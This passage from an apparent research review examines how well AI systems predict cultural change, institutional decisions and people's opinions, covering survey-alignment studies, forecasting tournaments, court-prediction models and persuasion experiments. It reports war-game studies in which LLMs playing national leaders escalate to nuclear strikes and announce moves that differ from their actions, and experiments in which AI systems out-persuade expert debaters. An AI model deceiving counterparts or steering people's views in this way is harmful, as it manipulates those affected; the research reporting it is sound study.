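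*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) found even less benefit from translation. Using the local language without naming the country moved three of four newer models slightly away from the answers of the people interviewed in that language. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when asked to predict how a person from the country would answer than when asked to play that person, and this held in all 13 combinations of language and country. The same was true of Qwen3 in 11 of the 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well either way. The models and questions were the same under both prompts, so this is fairly direct evidence that models predict people better when they aren't asked to imitate them. But each model gave only one answer per question, so the study tests knowledge of typical opinions, not of how much opinions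 vary.

Whether a country is Western does not fully explain how well models match its people's opinions. Liu and colleagues found surprisingly high alignment with Mongolia and Slovakia, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was no closer to Chinese opinion than other models were. Within Europe, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) reports the best match for Sweden and the worst for Bulgaria. It also reports that scores may be distorted because Claude Opus 4.7 and a Mistral model often chose the middle of the scale. Doing so raises a model's score in countries where people avoid extreme answers, even if the model knows nothing about those countries.

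A model can match people's answers to each survey question without reproducing how those answers fit together. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) found that models can match human averages while giving answers that follow overly simple principles. Li and Ji's simulated participants had the same fault, acting on their climate beliefs more consistently than real people do.

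### Stories and conventions that spread

Cultural change depends on what people pass on. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, in which one person reads a story and retells it from memory, the next person retells that version, and so on. They then compare the versions to see which details survive.

In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran five preregistered experiments of this kind with ChatGPT, using stories from earlier studies of people. They had the model summarise each story and then summarise its own summaries. Like people, it tended to keep content that was negative, threatening or social, fitted gender stereotypes, or described biologically impossible things.

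A model can share a human bias and still mispredict its effect. Suppose a rumour contains a threatening detail, which each person retelling it keeps with a probability of 0.9, and a dull one, which each keeps with a probability of 0.8. In chains of five retellings, the threatening detail survives 59 percent of the time and the dull one 33 percent. A model that keeps them with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 shares the human bias towards threatening details, but the dull detail would survive in only 8 percent of its chains, because the error compounds with each retelling.

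To test whether a model can predict how a story will change, researchers would have to show it the original, ask which details will survive five human retellings, and then have chains of people retell the story. No published study appears to have done this. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) instead examines where models' own retellings drift. Open-ended instructions pulled texts more strongly towards a model's usual style than narrow ones did, so the wording of the task can change how biased a model appears.

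Other researchers let populations of LLM agents interact. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), Perez and colleagues had agents pass stories through social networks. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which each could give up resources to benefit another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised newcomers, who wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. Since the rules were the same, at least two of these populations must be poor models of how people would play the game.

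It is also unclear whether selection caused the changes. If a model tends to write a friendlier strategy each time it revises one, cooperation will rise even if survival doesn't depend on success. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and adds a neutral condition without selection to its own experiment. If a trait increases just as much in that condition, selection does not explain the increase.

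A few simulations do allow a comparison with people. In a 2018 experiment with human participants, Damon Centola and colleagues found that a committed minority of about a quarter could overturn a group's convention for naming things. In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues found that committed minorities could also overturn conventions among LLM agents, but the share needed varied widely between models. A council that used such agents to predict when brown lawns will become normal could therefore get different answers from different models.

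### What models know about past change

Long-running surveys allow a more direct test. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries. Each pair shows how people in a country answered the same question in two different years between 1985 and 2022. In France, for instance, 46.5 percent agreed in 2010 that we worry too much about the environment and too little about prices and jobs, but only 17.4 percent agreed in 2020. Six models, including GPT-5.4, had to predict the distribution of answers for each year.

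The models' predictions hardly changed with the year. In 80 to 87 percent of the pairs in which opinion had clearly moved, the predictions for the earlier and later years were both closer to the same year's real answers. Depending on the model, the two predictions were identical in 10 to 56 percent of these pairs. Naming the year in the prompt made predictions worse about as often as it made them better, although naming the earlier year helped when opinion had changed a lot.

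Accuracy also depended on the subject. When opinion on family and life priorities had shifted strongly, models got the direction right in 82 to 94 percent of cases, but only in about 50 percent on democracy and social inequality. Models reproduce the general trend towards liberal family values well because people have written so much about it. Changes in attitudes to democracy differ more from country to country. In Bangladesh, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 to 39 percent between 1996 and 2018. A test based only on the most common answer would have missed this change, because "very bad" remained the most common.

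Models did worse outside the West mainly on questions where opinion had changed. On World Values Survey questions with stable answers, they predicted both years accurately in 71 to 73 percent of cases in Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa. When opinion had shifted strongly, they did so in 35 percent of cases for Western countries and an average of 16 percent for the Middle East, North Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. The gap was smaller in the other survey programme that Saha and colleagues used. All these results somewhat overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers first removed the quarter of questions on which each model showed the least knowledge.

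In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested how well four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could place 40 countries on a map of cultural values. The map's two dimensions run from traditional to secular values and from a concern with security to a concern with self-expression. All four models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, with average errors of 0.15 to 0.24 on a map where the typical country lies 0.40 from the centre. Four of the five largest errors were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and the smallest was for Iran, so wealth and the amount of available text don't fully explain what models get wrong.

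On average, the models' estimates for countries best matched surveys taken 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. Part of this lag may be an artefact, because random errors can put an estimate closest to an older survey but never to a future one. The evidence that the models understated change is firmer. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced a median of only 45 to 68 percent of the distance.

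The models usually got the general direction right, but nearly every country had moved towards secular and self-expressive values, so a model could do this by moving them all the same way. To test whether the models also captured when each country changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's steps and checked whether the correct order fit the real changes better than a random one. It fit clearly better for Gemini 3.6 Flash and barely better for Claude. For GPT-5.5 it fit better only when the test was limited to countries with four surveys, and for Qwen3.6-Plus it never did. Six countries had reversed course, and the four models produced a sharp turn of roughly the right size in 4 of the 24 cases.

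All of these surveys ended before the newer models were trained, and many of the results are public, so they may have been in the training data. Good scores would therefore have been weak evidence of foresight. Poor scores are more informative, because a system that cannot describe how values changed in the past has an unreliable basis for predicting how they will change.

### Forecasts of what comes next

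People are not very good at forecasting cultural change either. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of social scientists predicted trends in political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and similar measures. In the first, 86 teams received the historical data and submitted a forecast for each month of the coming year. In the second, 120 teams could update their forecasts after six months.

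On average, the scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as predicting the historical average, assuming that the next value will be the same as the current one apart from random movement, or extending a straight line through past data. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Grossmann and colleagues report that scientists were more accurate if they knew the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on earlier data.

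An AI system's forecasts should be compared with those of simple methods, such as extending the current trend, which set a low baseline. Suppose 40 percent of residents disapproved of watering lawns five years ago and 50 percent do now. A system that forecasts 60 percent in five years has only extended the trend. It would show more understanding by correctly predicting that the trend will stop after a wet summer.

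No adequate test of this kind seems to exist for AI systems. Nobody appears to have entered an AI system in a comparable tournament, or scored a system's forecasts of norms against surveys carried out after its training ended. One of the nearest tests, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), compares models' estimates of candidates' popularity with exit polls from the 2024 US election, so it tests knowledge of opinion at one moment rather than forecasts of change.

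AI systems have done very well at other forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system's accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction platforms and half from data on conflicts, economies, financial markets and Wikipedia pages, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* None of those data sources is a survey of norms. Success at predicting next month's riots in the Philippines or next year's inflation expectations gives some reason to expect success at predicting opinion too, but slow changes in values may require different evidence.

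Models can help fill gaps in past surveys. Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee fine-tuned models on a US survey that has run since 1972, then used them to estimate opinion in years when the survey left a question out. Estimated and real levels of support correlated at 0.98. A high correlation is fairly easy to get on this task. If 40 percent of people agreed in 2010 and 50 percent in 2014, about 45 percent is the obvious guess for 2012, and the large differences between questions raise the correlation further. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) also reports good predictions for survey waves that were not in the training data. Neither result shows that a model could predict the next shift in opinion.

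Researchers could also train a model only on text written before, say, 1950 and ask it to forecast the following decades. This would provide many forecasts that can be checked against known outcomes the model did not see in training. Telling a present-day model to pretend that it is 1950 is not enough. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that such prompting does not even reproduce a period's prose style. Further training on old texts produced writing that fooled an automated judge but not human readers, and the paper tentatively concludes that models may have to learn from period texts from the start.

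A simpler option is to register forecasts now. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* did this without AI. It published forecasts for 102 moral issues in advance, along with the rule for scoring them against a benchmark and a continuation of past trends. Developers could do the same with their models for the next wave of the World Values Survey, which was still unreleased when Saha and colleagues wrote.

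### Why culture is hard to score

Even a well-designed test would have few independent cases. Daryani and colleagues had data on 40 countries, but these countries influence each other and mostly moved in the same direction. If a model gets ten of them right because it predicts a general drift towards secular values, that amounts to one correct prediction rather than ten. Dividing countries into regions or adding more questions increases the number of data points much more than the amount of evidence.

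Forecasts of cultural change are also slow to test. Waves of the World Values Survey are usually several years apart, and developers will have replaced the model that made the forecast by the time the next wave arrives. Forecasts for the next month can be checked sooner, but values change so little in a month that it is hard to be more accurate than a prediction of no change.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure values. Vietnam appeared to reverse course on the map that Daryani and colleagues used, but it moved in an almost straight line on another established index of the same values. A model that predicted steady change in Vietnam would be right only by the second measure.

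Forecasts of which songs, jokes or slogans will become popular can be checked much sooner, but chance strongly affects popularity. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts divided more than 14,000 people among separate versions of a music website. Where visitors could see what others in their version had downloaded, the same song could become a hit in one version and do poorly in another. The noise ceiling for such forecasts is therefore well below a perfect score, and nobody can estimate it in ordinary life because each song is released only once. Earlier tests of whether a reader will click on a headline or like a post avoid this difficulty, but they don't show what will spread.

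AI systems are also changing the cultures they are supposed to predict. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) found that people can learn strategies from a machine and pass them on to others. Something similar could happen with norms. Suppose a system predicts that brown lawns will soon be normal, and the council prints this in its newsletter. Households that were waiting for their neighbours to go first may then stop watering, and the forecast would score well partly because it helped cause the result.

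## Forecasting the decisions of courts, governments and other institutions

A council or court can reach a decision that a poll of its members would not have predicted. Suppose three committee members each have a 60 percent chance of voting for a motion that needs a majority. If they vote independently, the chance that at least two of them support it is:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

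Suppose each member of a three-person committee has a 60 percent chance of voting yes, and a motion passes by majority. If the members always vote together, it passes with probability 0.6, but other voting patterns give very different results. If the committee votes two to one in favour 90 percent of the time, with each member equally likely to dissent, and unanimously against otherwise, the probability is 0.9. If it votes unanimously in favour 40 percent of the time and otherwise has a single yes vote, equally likely to come from any member, the probability is 0.4. A system that gets each member's probability right can therefore be badly wrong about the committee unless it also models how the members' votes are correlated, which may be due to a shared party, a persuasive chair or a bargain.

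The voting rule also affects the forecast. The dry town's nine councillors need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, to pass the water charge. If each of them independently has a 60 percent chance of supporting it, the charge has a 48 percent chance of passing. It would have a 73 percent chance if a simple majority of five were enough. If all nine always vote together, the chance is 60 percent under either rule.

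The order of votes can also affect the outcome. Suppose three councillors have to choose between the charge, a hosepipe ban and doing nothing. The first ranks the options in that order. The second prefers the ban, then nothing, then the charge. The third prefers nothing, then the charge, then the ban. Two of the three prefer the charge to the ban, two prefer the ban to nothing, and two prefer nothing to the charge. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins, provided that everyone votes for what they prefer, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

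Members also vote against their own opinions. A judge may follow a precedent she thinks is wrong, and a councillor who dislikes the charge may support it in exchange for a footbridge in his ward.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a high score in forecasting competitions on global affairs would be evidence of skill at political strategy, and AI systems now get such scores.

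ForecastBench uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in a system's training data. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a system from the company Cassi AI was the first to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on questions from prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, considers the platform questions a better test of judgement than questions generated from databases, because many of them concern one-off events. It still considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI surpassing them.

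The human side of this comparison is weak because it consists of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that superforecasters normally discuss and update their forecasts, and that teams do better than individuals. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

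Entrants can also see each question's prediction market price from ten days before the forecast was due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score someone would get by submitting that price unchanged. Scores run from 0 to 100, and always forecasting 50 percent gives a score of 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models without the price | 51.5 |
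| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Submitting the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Dominus is a pseudonymous forum author, but published the method and code. The analysis shows that a score of 70 on these questions isn't evidence of insight into institutions. The best systems may still be forecasting independently rather than copying the market, because a good independent forecast will often be close to the market price.

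The forecasting platform Metaculus has fresher human comparisons. Each season it combines the forecasts of ten leading AI systems and compares them with the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters. On a yes-or-no question, the score is:

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability for the actual outcome ÷ professionals' probability for it)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score against professional forecasters, which was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a 70 percent chance, a score of −20.03 would mean the AI team gave it 57 percent, and −0.26 would mean 69.8 percent. The professionals' lead in the two 2026 tournaments was not statistically significant. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

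*Spring 2026 FutureEval Analysis* (Wilson, 2026) compares professionals with an AI team on 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64 percent of them, but when the AI team won, it often won by larger margins. The uncertainty range ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the AI team could have been slightly better or noticeably worse.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting competition open to people and AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours, and it beat four well-funded startups. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

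Luck also affects who wins. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a tournament with 50 questions, a forecaster who adds considerable noise to the true probabilities has a 24 percent chance of beating one who states them exactly. A single win like Liang's is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the tournament has many more than 50 questions. The three AI systems in the top five and the results against the professionals are stronger evidence that the best systems are now about as good as very good human forecasters.

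None of these competitions seems to have published how many of its questions concern institutional decisions, or a separate score for them. Their questions also cover other subjects, so a system could do very well overall and still be mediocre at predicting what parliaments will do. Hindustan Times printed three sample questions from the Cup. One asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development, and the others were about a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. Metaculus's spring questions included whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May and how many cars Tesla would deliver. According to Good Judgment, ForecastBench's market questions include some on World Cup goals and July temperatures.

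*A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has a narrower focus. It covers 37 possible events that would erode democracy, such as mass pardons for the president's associates, eleven of which had happened. It compares forecasts from political scientists, Metaculus users and AI systems. The AI systems gave a higher probability than the other two groups that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026. Both the political scientists and the AI systems forecast that if the Justice Department investigated a prominent opposition figure, charges would probably follow but a conviction would not.

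These forecasts preceded the outcomes, so hindsight cannot have helped. But Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, generated its system's forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus forecasts date from 11 August. Anyone who scores them will have to allow for the eight more weeks of news available for the Metaculus forecasts.

### Courts and legislatures

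Predicting the votes of an institution's members and predicting its decisions are separate skills, as a study of the US Supreme Court shows. For the term that began in 2002, Theodore Ruger, Andrew Martin and colleagues collected predictions from legal experts and a simple statistical model before the Court decided each case. The experts predicted individual justices' votes about as well as the model did (68 against 67 percent), but they were right about only 59 percent of case outcomes, compared with about 75 percent for the model. The model was better at predicting the justices in the middle, whose votes decided close cases, while the experts were better at predicting the most ideological justices, whose votes rarely changed a result.

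The Court overturns roughly two thirds of the decisions it reviews in a typical year, so a forecaster who always predicts a reversal will usually beat the experts' 59 percent. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman reported in 2017 that their model had correctly predicted 70.2 percent of the Court's outcomes over almost two centuries. For each term, they trained it only on earlier terms. Over the last hundred years, it beat a similarly simple baseline by nearly five percent. The model's skill was modest but real, and it came from records of past votes rather than an understanding of legal arguments.

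Another method is to simulate each judge with a language model and count the votes. In 2023, Sil Hamilton trained nine small models on the opinions of nine US Supreme Court justices. Together, the models predicted the Court's decisions only somewhat better than chance. Current models are far more capable, but their training data covers most of the Court's past decisions, so a convincing test would have to use pending cases.

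Party membership often makes it easy to predict how a legislator will vote, but most bills never reach a final vote. Of nearly 70,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2015, 2,513 became law, so always predicting failure would be right 96 percent of the time. John Nay, who collected these figures, trained models on earlier Congresses and had them estimate each bill's chances in the next one. When a bill had just been introduced, facts such as whether its sponsor belonged to the majority party were more informative than its text, which makes sense because the majority party usually controls the agenda.

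As with the Supreme Court model, the outcomes came after the training data, but the researcher could already look them up. Neither study was as strict a test as a live tournament, and neither tested a current LLM.

### Central banks and international bargaining

Central-bank decisions are good test cases because they are regular and clearly defined, and financial markets provide a strong baseline, though one that often leaves little room for improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that before the US Federal Reserve's January 2026 meeting, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of unchanged interest rates at 99 percent. That forecast earns a Brier score of 0.0001 if rates stay unchanged, so no forecaster could show much more skill than the market at such a meeting.

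The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market and superforecasters on the Fed's decisions since November 2024. Good Judgment reports that the newspaper took precautions to keep the model from having access to the outcomes, and that the system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers for the April 2026 meeting. A system that uses market forecasts can match the market with little knowledge of how the Fed makes decisions.

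Superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than futures prices in 2024 and 2025, according to a Financial Times analysis quoted in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at times below 90. Good Judgment sees this as superior judgement, but testing that would take at least three years. If the market was at 92 percent, a forecaster who said 100 percent instead would improve the Brier score by 0.0064 when the cut happened and worsen it by 0.1536 when it didn't. One mistake would therefore cancel the gains from 24 successes, and the Fed usually holds only eight scheduled meetings a year.

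Forecasts of international bargaining are harder to test because negotiations differ so much. *The European Union Decides*, a 2006 book by Robert Thomson and colleagues, compared formulas for predicting the outcomes of more than sixty legislative proposals that the EU had already decided on. The researchers asked experts what each government wanted and how much it cared. Averages of the governments' positions, weighted by their power and interest, generally predicted outcomes better than models built on the formal voting procedure. Formal rules may matter less in a body whose members expect to keep negotiating with each other and prefer not to outvote each other.

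AI systems can bargain in games. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, and finished in the top 10 percent of players who had taken part in more than one game. It had to predict other players and choose its moves accordingly, so the games tested functional theory of mind against real people. But unlike government negotiators, the players did not answer to a parliament and had nothing at stake beyond the game. No test on real negotiations seems to have compared an LLM's advance forecasts with a baseline such as the weighted average of the parties' positions.

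### Leaders in simulated crises

Researchers also have LLMs play national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five now-obsolete models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country and chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to behave as an assistant.

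In 2026, Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose what to announce and what to do, which did not have to match. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the 21 games, and no model surrendered. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a time limit, but escalated sharply when it was about to lose at a deadline.

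The models' reasoning about deception and credibility is impressive, and their behaviour matters if governments ask such systems for advice. But the games would be very poor forecasts of what leaders do, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, despite several serious crises between nuclear powers. The simulated leaders had no cabinet to convince, no generals who might refuse an order, and no families in the target area. They had also been given rules that included nuclear strikes among the normal moves.

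In a more direct comparison in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave LLMs and 214 national security experts the same fictional crisis between the US and China. The models' choices resembled the experts' overall but differed considerably on particular actions. Even a close match would have shown only that models can imitate experts in a war game, where experts may not act as they would in office.

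### Hindsight in tests on past events

Testing a system on past decisions is much faster than waiting for new ones, but the outcomes can leak into the test. For example, they may be in the training data, or a search may return an article updated after the event. Telling a model to ignore the outcomes works poorly. The 2026 paper *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions and found a 52 percent gap in performance between models given such instructions and models with no information about the outcomes.

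A little leakage is enough to make a system look exceptionally skilled. On the ForecastBench market questions that Dominus analysed, the superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market. A system that forecasts exactly as well as the market but finds the answers to one question in six would score about 0.084 (0.1003 × 5/6), nearly matching the superforecasters.

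The description of a case can also be influenced by its outcome. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that a program predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79 percent accuracy. The program read the facts from the Court's judgments, which a lawyer who wants a forecast before the hearing would not have. Judges who have already decided a case may describe its facts in a way that supports their decision.

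Masha Medvedeva and colleagues tested a program on the same court's decisions in 2020. It was right 75 percent of the time when they trained and tested it on cases from the same period, but only 58 to 68 percent of the time when it predicted later cases from earlier ones. It was also right 65 percent of the time when given only the judges' surnames. The program had therefore learned patterns that were partly specific to the period and the judges, and these patterns become less useful when either changes.

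### When a forecast changes the decision

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of a council vote can change the outcome, because councillors can read it. Suppose a system gives the water charge an 80 percent chance of passing and the local newspaper prints this. Opponents fill the public gallery, two councillors change their minds, and the motion fails. The forecast may have been well calibrated for the case where nobody published it. Publication can also help bring about the predicted result, as with the newsletter's forecast about brown lawns.

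Central bankers, including those at the Fed, watch market expectations and usually try not to surprise investors, so a price that implies a 99 percent chance of unchanged rates is also a reason not to change them. A system that follows the market will therefore look accurate partly because the Fed's rate-setting committee follows the market too.

Institutions and businesses have started to act on AI forecasts. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, the first author of the 2023 list of dangerous capabilities and a co-founder of Mantic, says that customers already use its system when making trading decisions. Mantic also supplies a large American company with scenarios for how regulation may develop and has worked for the British government. If that company lobbies against a rule because Mantic's system gave it a high probability, the rule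 may fail, which would lower the system's score even though the forecast was useful.

A founder of the forecasting company Preseen expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. If that happens, market prices will no longer be a separate human baseline, and an AI system that uses them will mostly be using other AI systems' forecasts.

To measure how much publishing a forecast affects the decision, researchers could choose at random which forecasts to publish, then compare the outcomes with those of decisions whose forecasts were kept secret. They would need many similar decisions, such as planning applications across hundreds of councils, so this wouldn't work with a single supreme court.

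### Causal models, base rates and news

Accurate forecasting may mean that a system understands how institutions work, because many political questions have no close precedent. To forecast whether a new coalition will pass a budget, a forecaster has to combine the parties' aims, the procedure, the timetable and what each party would lose from an election. A system that repeatedly does this well probably represents at least some of those causes. Copying the market also cannot explain profits from betting against it. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months.

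However, that return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case selected from a very large number of traders. Profits can also come from reading the news sooner than others. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, attributes the success of AI systems mainly to their ability to base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed research. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. This work is valuable and few people would have time for it, but it requires little insight into how Ethiopian parties or the Vatican make decisions.

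Base rates are especially effective in forecasting tournaments because things usually stay as they are. In Metaculus's spring tournament, 67 percent of the yes-or-no questions resolved to no, and the standard prompt for Metaculus's own AI systems includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This advice stops working when an institution changes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that giving extra weight to the status quo may also explain why human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

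Conditional questions can help separate the two views. These are questions about how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected this skill to improve gradually as models become more capable, but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

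A correct answer to a conditional question doesn't necessarily show that one event causes the other. A bad economy, for example, may help the opposition win and then continue after the election, so an opposition victory can predict a bad economy without causing it. The institute is therefore developing tests with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to measure the effect of that change. They can't do this with real governments, and it is uncertain whether skill in Freeciv will carry over to them.

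Base rates, research and market prices can explain most of the tournament results so far, so the results are weak evidence that AI systems have a causal model of institutions, though they don't rule it out. Forecasts made after a real institution changes its rules would be a better test. If the dry town's council lowered its threshold from two thirds to a simple majority, a system that relied on the council's record would keep forecasting the old pass rate. A system that modeled the rule's effect would raise its forecast much more for a motion with five likely supporters than for one with eight.

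## Experiments in which AI systems try to influence people

The dry town's council has two honest leaflets about the water charge. One explains that the money will repair leaking pipes, and the other that households using little water will pay less than they do now. A system that models each resident accurately could send each of them the leaflet they would find more persuasive. But a single leaflet that persuades almost everyone would also raise support, and writing it requires no knowledge of any individual. Influence can therefore come from modelling the person or from a strong message, and experiments can partly separate the two.

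### What knowing the person can add

Suppose the town consists of two equally large groups. The leaflet about pipes raises support by 6 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, and the leaflet about savings raises it by 2 points in the first and 6 in the second. If the council sends everyone the same leaflet, support rises by 4 points. If it sends every resident the leaflet that works better for their group, support rises by 6 points. If it chooses the better leaflet for 75 percent of residents and the other leaflet for the rest, support rises by 5 points (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2).

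For any share of residents sorted correctly, the gain over a single leaflet is:

gain = (2 × share sorted correctly − 1) × (larger effect − smaller effect) ÷ 2

Sorting at random gains nothing. Sorting with the best probes of real conversations, which distinguished two groups about 70 percent of the time, would gain 0.8 points here.

The gain also depends on how differently the groups respond. If each leaflet moves its target group by 4.5 points and the other group by 3.5, a single leaflet still yields 4 points on average, and giving each group the right leaflet yields only 4.5. A single leaflet improved enough to move everyone by 5 points would do better, and would require no information about the readers.

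Sorting people doesn't help the council choose what to send if the same leaflet works best on both groups. If the leaflet about pipes moves the groups by 6 and 3 points and the leaflet about savings moves them by 4 and 2, everyone should get the one about pipes. Sorting may still help the council find the more responsive group if it can't afford to write to everybody.

A chatbot can write a new argument for each person and change it after every reply, rather than just choose between two leaflets. This could considerably increase the gain from tailoring, but only if different arguments persuade different people.

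### AI systems against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

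The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
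| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

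The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore also tested AI systems that had to write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. These systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an uncertainty range from −1.7 to 1.6).

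The researchers assigned participants to the slow or the fast version at random, so this is strong evidence that the AI systems' lead depends on how much they can write. It is weaker evidence that the lead depends on facts, since a longer message also has more room for examples and answers to objections. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI.

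Attention to the individual seems to have mattered much less. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to listening when they were short of facts, which weakens the comparison.

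Making many arguments may also substitute for having a model of the listener. One explanation the researchers consider is that people who hear more claims are more likely to hear the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose one of ten possible arguments would win over the widower. Someone who knows him well needs to make only that argument, while someone who picks at random has a 30 percent chance of including it among three arguments and a 90 percent chance among nine. A system that writes fast enough could therefore influence him without understanding him, almost as reliably as someone who knows him well.

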